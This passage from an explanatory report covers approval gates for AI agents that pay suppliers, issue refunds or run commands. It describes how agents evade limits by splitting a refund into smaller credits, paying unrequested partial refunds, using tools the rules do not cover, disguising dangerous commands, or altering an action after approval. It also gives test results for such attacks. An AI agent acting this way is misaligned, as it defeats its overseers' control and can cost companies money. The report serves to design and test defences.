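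The sorting criteria affect different terms of the formula. A reversible action has a small L, even if the amount is large. If the agent pays an honest supplier $10,000 twice, the company may get the second payment back as a credit, but it may never recover the same sum from a fraudster. Changed bank details can signal fraud, so they raise p and tend to raise L. If one payment in 50 to a changed account were wrong, the stronger approver would be worth consulting above about $280, and the weaker above about $1,840. A single $5,000 limit for all payments would miss many of the changed-account payments worth checking.

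Companies rarely know p, but they can estimate it by counting the errors that reconciliation finds. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n payments contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so supporting a figure of 0.001 takes about 3,000 payments without an error. Even then, the figure may not hold after the company changes the model or its instructions, or once a fraudster starts sending forged invoices. If p is really 0.01, the stronger approver's threshold is about $560, and a company that set it at $5,600 would skip many reviews worth doing. Trying several values of p to see which decisions change is safer than relying on one estimate.

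The formula also leaves out the approver's own mistakes in the other direction. If an approver wrongly refuses a share f of the correct actions, at a cost of b each, the condition becomes

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × b.

If f is 1 per cent and b is $100, the stronger approver's threshold rises from about $5,600 to about $6,700. The formula also treats d as fixed, although people who receive more requests may examine each one less closely.

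### How harmful actions pass under a limit

An approval threshold works only if each request covers the full amount at stake. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve refunds above $500, and a customer asks for $1,200. An agent that issues three credits of $400 gives the customer the same money without the manager's approval. The agent need not intend to evade the rule, since it may just try the next action that works.

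Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a $500 refund limit in a simulation of Skilder, their company's product for controlling what agents can do. A user asked a support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, and the agent was supposed to refund nothing and refer the request to someone with more authority. Six models each tried the task ten times with direct access to a refund tool that had no limit, and a refund went through in 54 of the 60 runs.

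With the Skilder limit in place, no refund exceeded $500 in 60 runs. But only one attempt to exceed the limit reached the gate, so those runs are weaker evidence for the limit than they appear. In nine runs, the agent also paid a partial refund of $500 that nobody had requested, and a limit on each call would not stop it from paying a second.

A stricter rule worked better in another test by Stettler and colleagues. The agent had to open a ticket, offer the customer an extension and then offer a service credit before it could pay a refund. When only written policy required this order, agents paid too early in 5 to 18 of 30 runs, depending on how they received their tools. When a gate checked that the earlier steps had happened, no agent paid early in either of two setups of 30 runs each. Agents finished the whole task in 27 runs of one setup and 24 of the other. Some of the remaining runs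 failed because the agent did not recover after a refusal.

Purchases can add up in the same way as refunds. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A gate that examines one purchase at a time cannot detect this.

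Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance example in which a gate checks a total too early. An applicant's past losses stand at $210,000, below the $250,000 at which a manager must review the application. A later document adds $75,000, which takes the total past the threshold, but the gate has already run. An invoice could also get past a $5,000 limit if someone adds freight charges after the check. The remedy is to apply the rule again to the final amount just before payment.

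The other failure, in which programs clear exceptions before the gate counts them, is harder to notice. An application with three or more exceptions must go to a person, and this one starts with four. One program resolves an address mismatch, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as immaterial. Each program acts within its authority, but the gate then counts only one exception and lets the application through. An invoice agent allowed to mark price differences as immaterial could have the same effect, because it would be deciding which invoices the manager sees. Kurady and colleagues propose that the gate recount the exceptions from the original documents. They report no test of these remedies.

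An agent can also reach the same result through a tool that the approval rule doesn't cover. The five-plane paper describes a rule requiring approval for email to outsiders. The rule doesn't apply when an agent adds an outsider to a meeting, which sends them an invitation containing the meeting's details. Railway's original safeguard had a similar gap, since it delayed deletions made through the dashboard but not through the API.

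Rules that match the text of a command are especially likely to miss dangerous actions. Raghav and colleagues suggest a list of dangerous commands, including "rm -rf /" and "find / -delete", both of which erase files. A script containing one of these can have any name, so the command that runs it may match nothing on the list. Human approvers face the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and classed 31 as involving approval prompts that did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

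### Basing the rule on the effect

The five-plane paper proposes basing approval requirements on what an action does. Its example is a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, apply credits and change what a customer is entitled to. A rule that covers only the refund tool would not apply to credits or entitlement changes, although a free year of service may be worth as much as a refund. The paper gives every tool that can transfer value the same label, "disburse-value", and requires approval for any action with that label.

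According to the paper, this also stops an agent from splitting a large refund into small ones. It does if a person reviews every action with the label, but that includes each $5 goodwill credit, which would rarely be worth the reviewer's time. If the company restores a $500 threshold to avoid these reviews, an agent can again issue three $400 credits without approval. The company therefore needs to track a running total as well as have a rule about effects.

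The table compares three rules that each send amounts over $500 to an approver.

| What the agent does for one customer | Rule for the refund tool | Rule for any transfer of value | Rule for total value over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $1,200 | Approver | Approver | Approver |
| Grants a free year of service worth $1,200 | Allowed | Approver | Approver |
| Issues three credits of $400 | Allowed | Allowed | Approver from the second credit |
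| Refunds $400, then issues a $400 credit | Allowed | Allowed | Approver for the credit |

To state the last rule exactly, let v(a) be the value that action a gives to a recipient, and let V be the value that the recipient has received over the past 30 days, plus any payments still pending. The gate asks an approver when

V + v(a) > T,

where T is the threshold. Pending payments must count because an agent can submit three requests at almost the same moment. If V included only completed payments, all three might pass. The period should also move forward continuously. With a limit that resets at midnight, an agent could spend the full amount at 11.55 pm and again ten minutes later.

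*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, limits each transaction and keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include outstanding reservations. It keeps these totals separately for each agent, so a customer who deals with two agents could receive twice the limit. A company can prevent that by also keeping a total for each recipient. *AESP* allows an action if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so an emergency policy with a higher limit could override the ordinary one wherever both apply. This is a good reason for the protocol's requirement that a person authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions.

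Totalling payments by recipient works only if the company can tell which payments go to the same party. Kurady and colleagues point out that aliases and multiple accounts can split one party's total. Grouping suppliers by bank account and tax number would catch some of these cases, and a limit on the agent's total payments would catch some of the rest. For regular suppliers, the company can compare the total invoiced against each order with the order's value, which avoids sending every invoice from a large supplier to an approver.

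Someone must also label the tools and put a value on benefits such as free service. The rule would not cover a new tool without a label, so the gate should send that tool's actions to an approver until someone classifies it. The software built to accompany the five-plane paper replayed attacks involving confidential documents and delegated permissions, but not the refund example, so the paper's refund rule is still untested in that software.

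Better evidence supports judging commands by their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built and tested CAPER, a system for commands that coding agents run (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). They give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project determines what "clean" removes, and in one project it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

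CAPER saves a copy of the agent's working environment and runs the command there with no network connection. It records which files the command changes, whether it reads passwords or other protected data, and whether it tries to connect to another computer. A language model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

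The team compared CAPER with six existing systems. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with CAPER, against 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with the others. The team also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Of these, 7.8 per cent ended in harm with CAPER, against 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the existing systems. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and CAPER blocked 1 per cent of these. Giving the approver either predicted or observed effects reduced harm, but only observed effects also reduced the number of safe commands it blocked.

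Each system ran each task only once, and the tasks came from software development. A company could apply the same idea to its database agent by running a deletion on a recent copy of the database and counting the rows deleted. It cannot test a payment this way, because CAPER can reverse only what happens inside its own environment. For a payment, the gate has to calculate the effect beforehand from the amount, the recipient's account and what the company has already paid.

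## Tying an approval to one exact action

Once the gate has a payment's amount, recipient and account, it can show them to an approver. The approval then has to cover the exact payment that the executor makes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes, which are the programs that run an agent and its tools. Eight could be tested for whether an approval stays attached to the action a person saw, and in four of those the action could still change after the approval.

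PYMNTS reports that chief financial officers are moving approval outside the agent and tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account.

### From proposal to payment

Okafor asked agent A to enter the $18,400 invoice from the pump supplier. A colleague added the supplier's bank account to the register only last week, so the gate requires an approver. The payment then goes through five steps.

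1. Agent A proposes a structured action, a record with fixed fields: pay supplier 2207, account ending 4471, $18,400.00, invoice 3315.
2. The policy gate compares the fields with its rules, finds that the account is new, stores the proposal and sends it to Lindqvist.
3. Lindqvist sees the supplier, amount and account on a screen that the gate controls, and checks them against the order, the delivery note and the supplier's confirmation of its bank details.
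4. He agrees, and the gate issues a single-use approval, which is valid for one exactly specified action and consumed when that action runs.
5. The executor compares the payment it is about to make with the approval, marks the approval as used and instructs the bank.

The approval needs a compact way to identify the payment. The gate writes the fields in a standard order and format, then applies a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a digest. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second payment with the same one. If x is the proposed action, c(x) its standard written form and H the hash function, the approval stores

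h = H(c(x)).

The standard form matters because "$18,400" and "18400.00" mean the same amount but have different digests. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers purchases by agents, also requires one fixed format for the data behind a signed purchase.

The approval also records who gave it, a serial number s and an expiry time t. Before paying, the executor takes the payment x′ that it is about to send and checks that

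H(c(x′)) = h, now < t, and s ∉ S,

where S is the set of serial numbers already used. If all three conditions hold, it adds s to S and sends the payment.

The executor must also verify that the approval is genuine. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the approver's phone signs the digest with a key that the agent cannot reach. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that this phone signed the approval for this payment. As far as Kodathala and colleagues could tell from the documentation, none of the ten runtimes produces a record that an outsider could check this way. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual contributor's IETF draft, proposes a common format with similar properties but has no standing as an internet standard.

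The gate controls Lindqvist's screen because an agent that writes the description can leave out a detail the approver would object to, such as the recipient. Kodathala and colleagues compared the two arrangements, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98 per cent when trusted software generated the description from the action. With the software's description, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so the benefit for a human approver could be smaller.

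### What the re-check prevents

Suppose Lindqvist approves the payment at 10.00, and at 10.05 agent A follows an instruction hidden in an email and replaces the account number. The executor computes a digest that doesn't match the approved one and refuses the payment. Without that check, the money goes to the fraudster, and the ledger lists Lindqvist as the approver of a payment he never saw.

Even if a change is honest, such as the supplier adding $150 for freight, the approval no longer matches and Lindqvist must review the payment again. The company could avoid the second review by letting him approve any amount up to $18,600 for this invoice and account, but the agent would then choose the exact amount.

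Approvals are reused more often by accident than in an attack. For example, the executor sends a payment, the bank's reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. If the approval still works, the supplier is paid twice, for a total of $36,800. A list of used serial numbers prevents this, provided that the executor looks up the number and marks it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the executor could find the number unused for both.

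If the executor marks the approval as used and then crashes before paying, the supplier gets nothing, but if it pays first and crashes before marking, the supplier may be paid twice. The usual solution is to mark first and send the bank the serial number with the payment. After a crash, the executor can repeat the instruction with the same number, and a bank that supports this will ignore any duplicate.

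Lindqvist might also be on leave and never answer. If silence counted as consent, anyone could get a payment through by submitting it on a Friday evening. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends setting a time limit, having a second reviewer who can take over the request, and normally blocking the action if nobody responds. The pump supplier may then be paid late, but the company can usually fix that more easily than a payment to a fraudster.

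A digest does not protect against changes in the data that an action affects. Suppose an engineer approves a command that deletes all customer sessions older than a year, after seeing that it will remove 40,000 rows. Before it runs, a colleague imports three million old sessions from another system. The command hasn't changed, so the digest still matches, and the imported sessions are deleted too. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that an approval also cover the conditions under which it was given, and that the system recheck them just before acting. The gate could include the expected number of rows in the approval, and the executor could count them again before deleting anything. For the pump payment, the executor could confirm that the supplier register still lists the approved account.

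### Jing's test of the whole sequence

Little published evidence covers the sequence from proposal to re-check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It describes such a system, built with four roles for an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate allows each one, denies it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has affirmed, after checking the approval again. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and has no part in the decisions. If a person does not answer in time, the system denies the request.

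Jing wrote 313 test cases and fixed them before evaluating any version:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules | 122 |
| Actions altered after approval, and forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

These cases tested eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no controls to the complete design inside an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change. Jing's main measure is "effective attack success", the share of disguised operations that got through. It excludes five operations that could not have run on any system, leaving 117.

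The scoring counts every "ask" as if the agent had approved its own request. The rates therefore measure what the software stops when the approver approves everything, not how well a person would decide. A company with a careful approver should do better.

| Variant | Disguised operations that got through | Altered actions and misused approvals blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
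| Direct execution | 98.3% | Not reported | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
| Structured actions only | 4 of 18 | Not reported | 0% |
| Complete design | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Complete design with byte check | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| The same with sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

The table omits an intermediate version and a control from an earlier stage of the work, which Jing warns against reading as the behaviour of a real model. The row for structured actions covers only 18 cases because that variant could not accept the others, so its rate is not comparable with those in the other rows.

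In the byte check, the executor re-checks a file by comparing its exact contents with what was approved. An early version compared only the description of the action with the approval, so a script could change after approval and still run. Comparing the contents raised the number of blocked cases from 19 to 28 of 31. In a separate test with real deletions, two of seven altered actions destroyed a decoy file before the fix, and none of the seven ran after it. A version that did not mark approvals as used blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse one. Once the executor itself recorded each use, it blocked all of them.

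None of this affected the disguised operations, which were dangerous from the start. Checking that an action has not changed does not help if the gate was wrong to allow it. The sandbox did cut the number that got through from 36 to 9, but it did so by limiting what the executor could touch, much as a narrow credential does, rather than by dividing duties. A company that installed the gate and approvals without the sandbox should expect closer to 30.8 per cent of such attacks to get through.

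The 7.7 per cent is partly an estimate, because Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The similarity of the two rates offers little reassurance, because the model had predicted five successes among the 94 and none of them was among the five that occurred. One of the real successes deleted a decoy file outside the permitted folder without any sign of refusal. Better evidence for the sandbox comes from running 88 operations with and without it. Removing it let through 45 that it had stopped, and never caused an operation to be stopped.

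Openly dangerous operations are a risk too. Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent for the final variant, which matches 17 of the 74 such operations. Some of these may be requests that the gate would have sent to a person.

The controls blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 22 per cent. The first count of blocked tasks was 11, but Jing found that the model had wrongly classified five read-only tasks as attempts to write. All six denials came from the sandbox and none from the gate. The sandbox permitted a narrower set of folders than the gate, so a company could probably avoid some denials by making both permit the same folders.

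#### Instructions alone

Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling a model to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of disguised ones. When each model's majority answer was counted, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59 disguised operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

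The scoring again counts "ask" as permission, so a model that asked, as the instruction required, still counted as having let the operation through. GPT-6 Astra never refused. Across all its calls, including those about ordinary work, it chose to execute in 67.3 per cent and to ask in 32.7 per cent. The 94.7 per cent figure for disguised operations can therefore include cases where a model asked first. It shows how rarely the models refused outright, which is what matters if the agent can answer its own question.

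The models were also less consistent than a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Even at the setting meant to make output most repeatable, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

#### Lost records

The complete design recorded every decision, execution and result when only one program at a time wrote to the log. It lost 9.66 per cent of records when two programs wrote at once, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight, all without an error message.

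This fault is serious for a control that depends on history, because if the record of Okafor entering an invoice is missing, the system may let her approve it. Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file before writing. Repeated tests with up to eight writers then lost no records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company running several agents could test its own log in the same way, by having them all write at once and counting the records.

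Jing found four such defects, all through testing rather than design review. One was a programming error that made the system deny a class of legitimate requests, which looked like strictness. The system refused to act in only 87.5 per cent of the cases with deliberate faults.

Jing, an independent researcher, wrote the study alone and has submitted it to the IEEE, an engineering society, but it has not yet passed peer review. All the tests ran on one Windows machine and involved files and commands, with no payments or human approvers. The attacker could not alter the gate, its rules or the log. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, so the results do not show whether the design would stop one agent from approving another's request. The byte check and the sandbox have the strongest support, because Jing tested each by adding it to an otherwise unchanged system.

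### Dynamic linking in European payments

European banks have for years had to tie each approval to an exact payment. When a customer pays online, EU rules generally require the bank to verify the customer's identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a 2018 regulation, adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and generate a code that is specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes.

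The bank must also protect the information it displays to the payer at every stage, much as the gate controls Lindqvist's screen. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, but its preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code.

Accounts payable usually pays suppliers in batches, for which Article 5 requires the code to be specific only to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a batch pays $18,400 to the pump supplier and $3,000 to a cleaning firm. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so the code can still match. A company can close this gap in its own system by computing the digest over the whole list, including each account and amount.

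A valid code on a batch of payments proves that the list has not changed since approval, but it is little evidence that the approver read each line. According to a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. According to another question to the EBA, making the payer aware of every payee is impractical.

### Signed mandates for agents that buy things

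The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses the same idea for purchases by agents. A mandate is a digitally signed authorisation, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

Suppose the water company's agent buys a replacement pump online while Lindqvist is at his desk. The merchant signs a record of the final order, and the agent puts the digest of that record into both mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model, shows Lindqvist the purchase and gets his signature. The merchant and the payment companies then check the signature and the digest independently. If someone attaches the payment mandate to a different order, the digests differ and the payment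 fails.

AP2 also allows an agent to make purchases when the user is not present. The user first signs an "open" mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price. The agent later assembles an order and signs the final, or "closed", mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandates fall within the user's limits. The user has approved only a range of purchases, and the agent both proposes and authorises the exact one. That may be reasonable for purchases such as printer paper, but it does not divide the duties for any single purchase. AWS's guidance on agents accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each covers only a specific command, set of parameters or resource, but advises against approvals that cover all future operations of one type.

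The AP2 specification divides the work into five roles, including the shopping agent, the merchant and the trusted surface, but one entity can play several or all of them. A company that needs two separate parties has to add that requirement itself.

A signature by itself does not prevent reuse. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) simulated AP2 as it stood before version 0.2. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of the attempts to use a mandate twice or redirect it to another merchant. Adding two checks stopped every attempt. One accepted each mandate's serial number only once, and the other compared the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with those in the mandate. Each check stopped attacks that the other missed. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a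 second, so speed is no reason to leave it out. The results come from a simulation of the researchers' own system, though Jing also found a benefit from consuming approvals.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added defences against reuse. One rule bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives notice that the last one was rejected. Because this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the parties receiving mandates need to enforce the limit as well. Under the paper's security requirements, whoever verifies a closed mandate must reject it if it is presented again, and must check that repeated purchases under an open mandate stay within its total.

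They also identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a test system because no complete public deployment existed. Their main conclusion is that a mandate protects the details of a transaction after someone signs it, but the agent may have assembled those details from a false product listing or a manipulated message. The same applies to invoices. If a forged invoice persuades both agent A and Lindqvist that the supplier has changed banks, every digest will match and the executor will pay the wrong account, as approved.

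### Approval by m of n people

A company may want more than one approver for its most dangerous actions. Under an m-of-n rule, a request needs approval from any m members of a team of n. A three-of-five rule can still work when two people are away, and a dishonest approver would need two others to approve a request.

AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes a request that waits while the approvers receive an email and vote. In its example, a team of five has a threshold of three. After the third approval, AWS checks that the requester still has permission to perform the operation, then runs it automatically. A request lasts 24 hours, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, and a missing answer counts as a rejection.

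Snowflake, a company that hosts databases, made multi-party approval generally available on 4 August 2026 (*Multi-party Approval (General availability)*, 2026). Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* explains that after a request is approved, the requester must submit exactly the same database command again within three days, and the system compares it with the approved one. A request expires after three days by default if too few people approve it, and a single rejection ends it at once.

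That last difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose each approver misses 20 per cent of wrong requests, independently of the others, and everyone votes. If a rejection only counts as a missing approval, the chance that a wrong request gets through is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Approvals required | Wrong requests that get through |
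|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% |

Requiring two approvals from a team of five is worse than requiring one from a single person, because any two of the five who miss the problem can approve the request. If one rejection ends the request and votes arrive one at a time, the first two voters must both miss the problem, so the chance of approving a bad request falls to 4 per cent. But one mistaken or obstructive approver can then block legitimate work. Results will also be worse than those in the table if approvers assume that a colleague has already checked the details, since their errors are no longer independent.

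The approvers must also be separate from the requester. By default, Snowflake counts the requester's own approval if the requester is on the list of approvers, so under the default requirement of two approvals, only one other person has to agree. If an administrator lowers the requirement to one, the requester can approve the request alone. Snowflake recommends at least two approvals for every rule, but a company applying segregation of duties strictly would also turn off self-approval. Accounts meant for software cannot be approvers, which at least stops an agent with such an account from approving requests.

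An administrator who can reset an approver's login could cast that person's vote. To prevent this, AWS began requiring a one-time password for each vote in February 2026, sent to the approver's registered email address (AWS, 2026). Both services also require approval for changes to the approval arrangements themselves, because an administrator could otherwise replace the approvers before making the request.

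An approval team can stop working without anyone noticing, because people leave or stop reading the emails. If a team needs approval from three of its five members and three are inactive, it can't approve anything. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which approvers still respond. If nobody can approve a request in an emergency, Snowflake's support staff can step in after a formal request.

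Both services protect only a fixed list of operations. AWS's list includes restoring access to an isolated backup vault, according to *What is Multi-party approval?*. Snowflake's list covers security settings, administrators' roles, encryption keys and how long the system retains data, but not deleting tables. An agent with permission to delete tables could therefore delete them without anyone's approval, even in an account where two people must approve a change to the password policy. To cover table deletions or supplier payments, the company has to put the m-of-n rule in its own policy gate and keep the necessary credentials with the executor.

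## How well human approvers catch bad actions

Adding approvers helps only if each of them catches enough wrong requests. If each independently misses 80 per cent, a rule that requires approval from two of three people lets through 89.6 per cent, which is worse than asking one person. Any company that relies on human approval therefore needs to estimate what share of wrong requests a person stops.

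### What counts as meaningful approval

The log entry for an approval looks the same whether the manager checked every detail or clicked "approve" without reading. An approval is meaningful only if the approver could recognise a wrong action and was free to refuse it. That requires four conditions, and a company can test for each.

| The approver needs | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The facts | Show a colleague one correct and one wrong request, exactly as the approver would see them, and ask which is wrong |
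| Enough time | Time one careful check, multiply by the day's requests, and compare the total with the hours available |
| Competence | Ask the approver to predict what an action will do, then run it on a copy of the system |
| The power to refuse | Look for past refusals that managers upheld, including some that delayed urgent work |

An approver can have all four and still not look. To find out, the company can plant bad actions among the real requests. If the approver stops k of n planted actions, the estimated catch rate is

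d = k / n.

The company should also count how many harmless requests the approver refuses, because someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database vendor MongoDB, also argues for measurement in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He says a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. That expense is hard to justify if nobody has measured what the checks achieve.

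### Three reviewers at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send a routine interest payment of $7.8 million. Instead it repaid the whole loan, about $894 million, which was not due until 2023 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022).

Three people agreed to a Citibank payment that mistakenly sent out a loan's principal along with the interest, according to the trial court's judgment of February 2021. A contractor's employee entered the payment, a second employee of the contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. The bank's loan software could pay the interest only by treating the whole loan as repaid, so staff had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account. The first employee filled in only one, and all three people believed that was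 enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was meant to leave.

Citibank's three reviewers shared a mistaken belief about what the software's fields did, so the second and third reviewers added almost nothing. They had the power to refuse, but they didn't know the total about to leave the bank. A screen showing "$894 million will leave the bank" would probably have helped more than a fourth reviewer.

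Citibank staff noticed the error during a routine review of the accounts the next morning, after the money had gone. Some recipients returned it, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million between them. The trial court let them keep it, but an appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022. That December, Citibank settled with all ten, according to the case record in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

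### Double checks by nurses

Hospital studies are better evidence of how often second checks fail than one famous mistake. Two nurses often check a drug before giving it to a patient, and researchers have watched them do it.

How well a second nurse catches a dosing error depends a lot on what that nurse already knows. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the doctor's order without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe, saying that it contains five units of insulin and asking the second nurse to confirm it.

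For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
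|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In one study of medication checks, nurses almost never checked doses independently, although an audit of their signatures would have shown excellent compliance. Where policy required a check, checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether independent checking works.

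Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416. Errors were less likely in the double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more carefully when they have asked for the check because something seemed odd. But the study was observational, so it cannot rule out that nurses who choose to double-check are simply more careful.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found not enough evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. It rated three of the studies as good quality. One of these linked double checks with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

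*Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, is more favourable about human checking. The institute cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95 per cent of errors, and calculates that such a check could reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That calculation uses one of the highest catch rates in the paper's table. With a catch rate of 33 per cent, also in the table, the error rate would fall only to 6.7 per cent.

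Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in a simulated emergency for *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. According to ISMP's summary, nurses checking alone caught 9 per cent of dosing errors and 54 per cent of cases where a drug was in the wrong vial. Pairs of nurses caught 33 and 100 per cent. The second nurse helped in both cases, but the kind of error mattered more. A nurse can see that a vial is wrong, but has to recalculate a dose from the patient's weight to find out that it is wrong. A payment to the wrong account is more like a wrong dose, because an approver can't detect it just by looking at it.

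Instructions can also make a large difference. In another simulation that ISMP cites, nurses using a checklist caught 15 per cent of errors in which the drug was for a different patient. When the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80 per cent. Approvers may therefore catch more bad payments if the approval screen reads "Does the account number match the supplier's confirmation?" rather than "Approve this payment?"

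Even an independent approver will miss some errors. ISMP distinguishes errors that originate with one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the person's surroundings, such as misreading the label on a badly designed package. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. The Citibank error was mostly of the second type, as is approving a convincing forged invoice.

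In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks or did them less thoroughly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk was low. A finance office at the end of the month has most of these problems. ISMP adds that people often stop looking once the first details seem right, or assume that a colleague will catch whatever they miss.

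#### Making a payment check independent

When an agent proposes a payment, the human approver usually sees the agent's answer before judging the payment independently. For example, an approver who opens a request to pay an $18,400 pump invoice sees the agent's figures, perhaps with a note that they match the order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring.

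The policy gate could instead withhold the agent's proposal until Lindqvist has entered the amount due and the last four digits of the account, using the order, the delivery note and the supplier's confirmation of its bank details. Software would then compare his entries with the proposal. This takes longer than clicking a button, so a company would want to reserve it for payments such as the first one to a new account. It also fails if the confirmation is forged, since Lindqvist would copy the fraudster's digits from it.

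### Anthropic's test of 1,053 approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of people approving an agent's actions, as part of its case for having an AI model approve them instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking many users to approve each action and would rely on this automated check.

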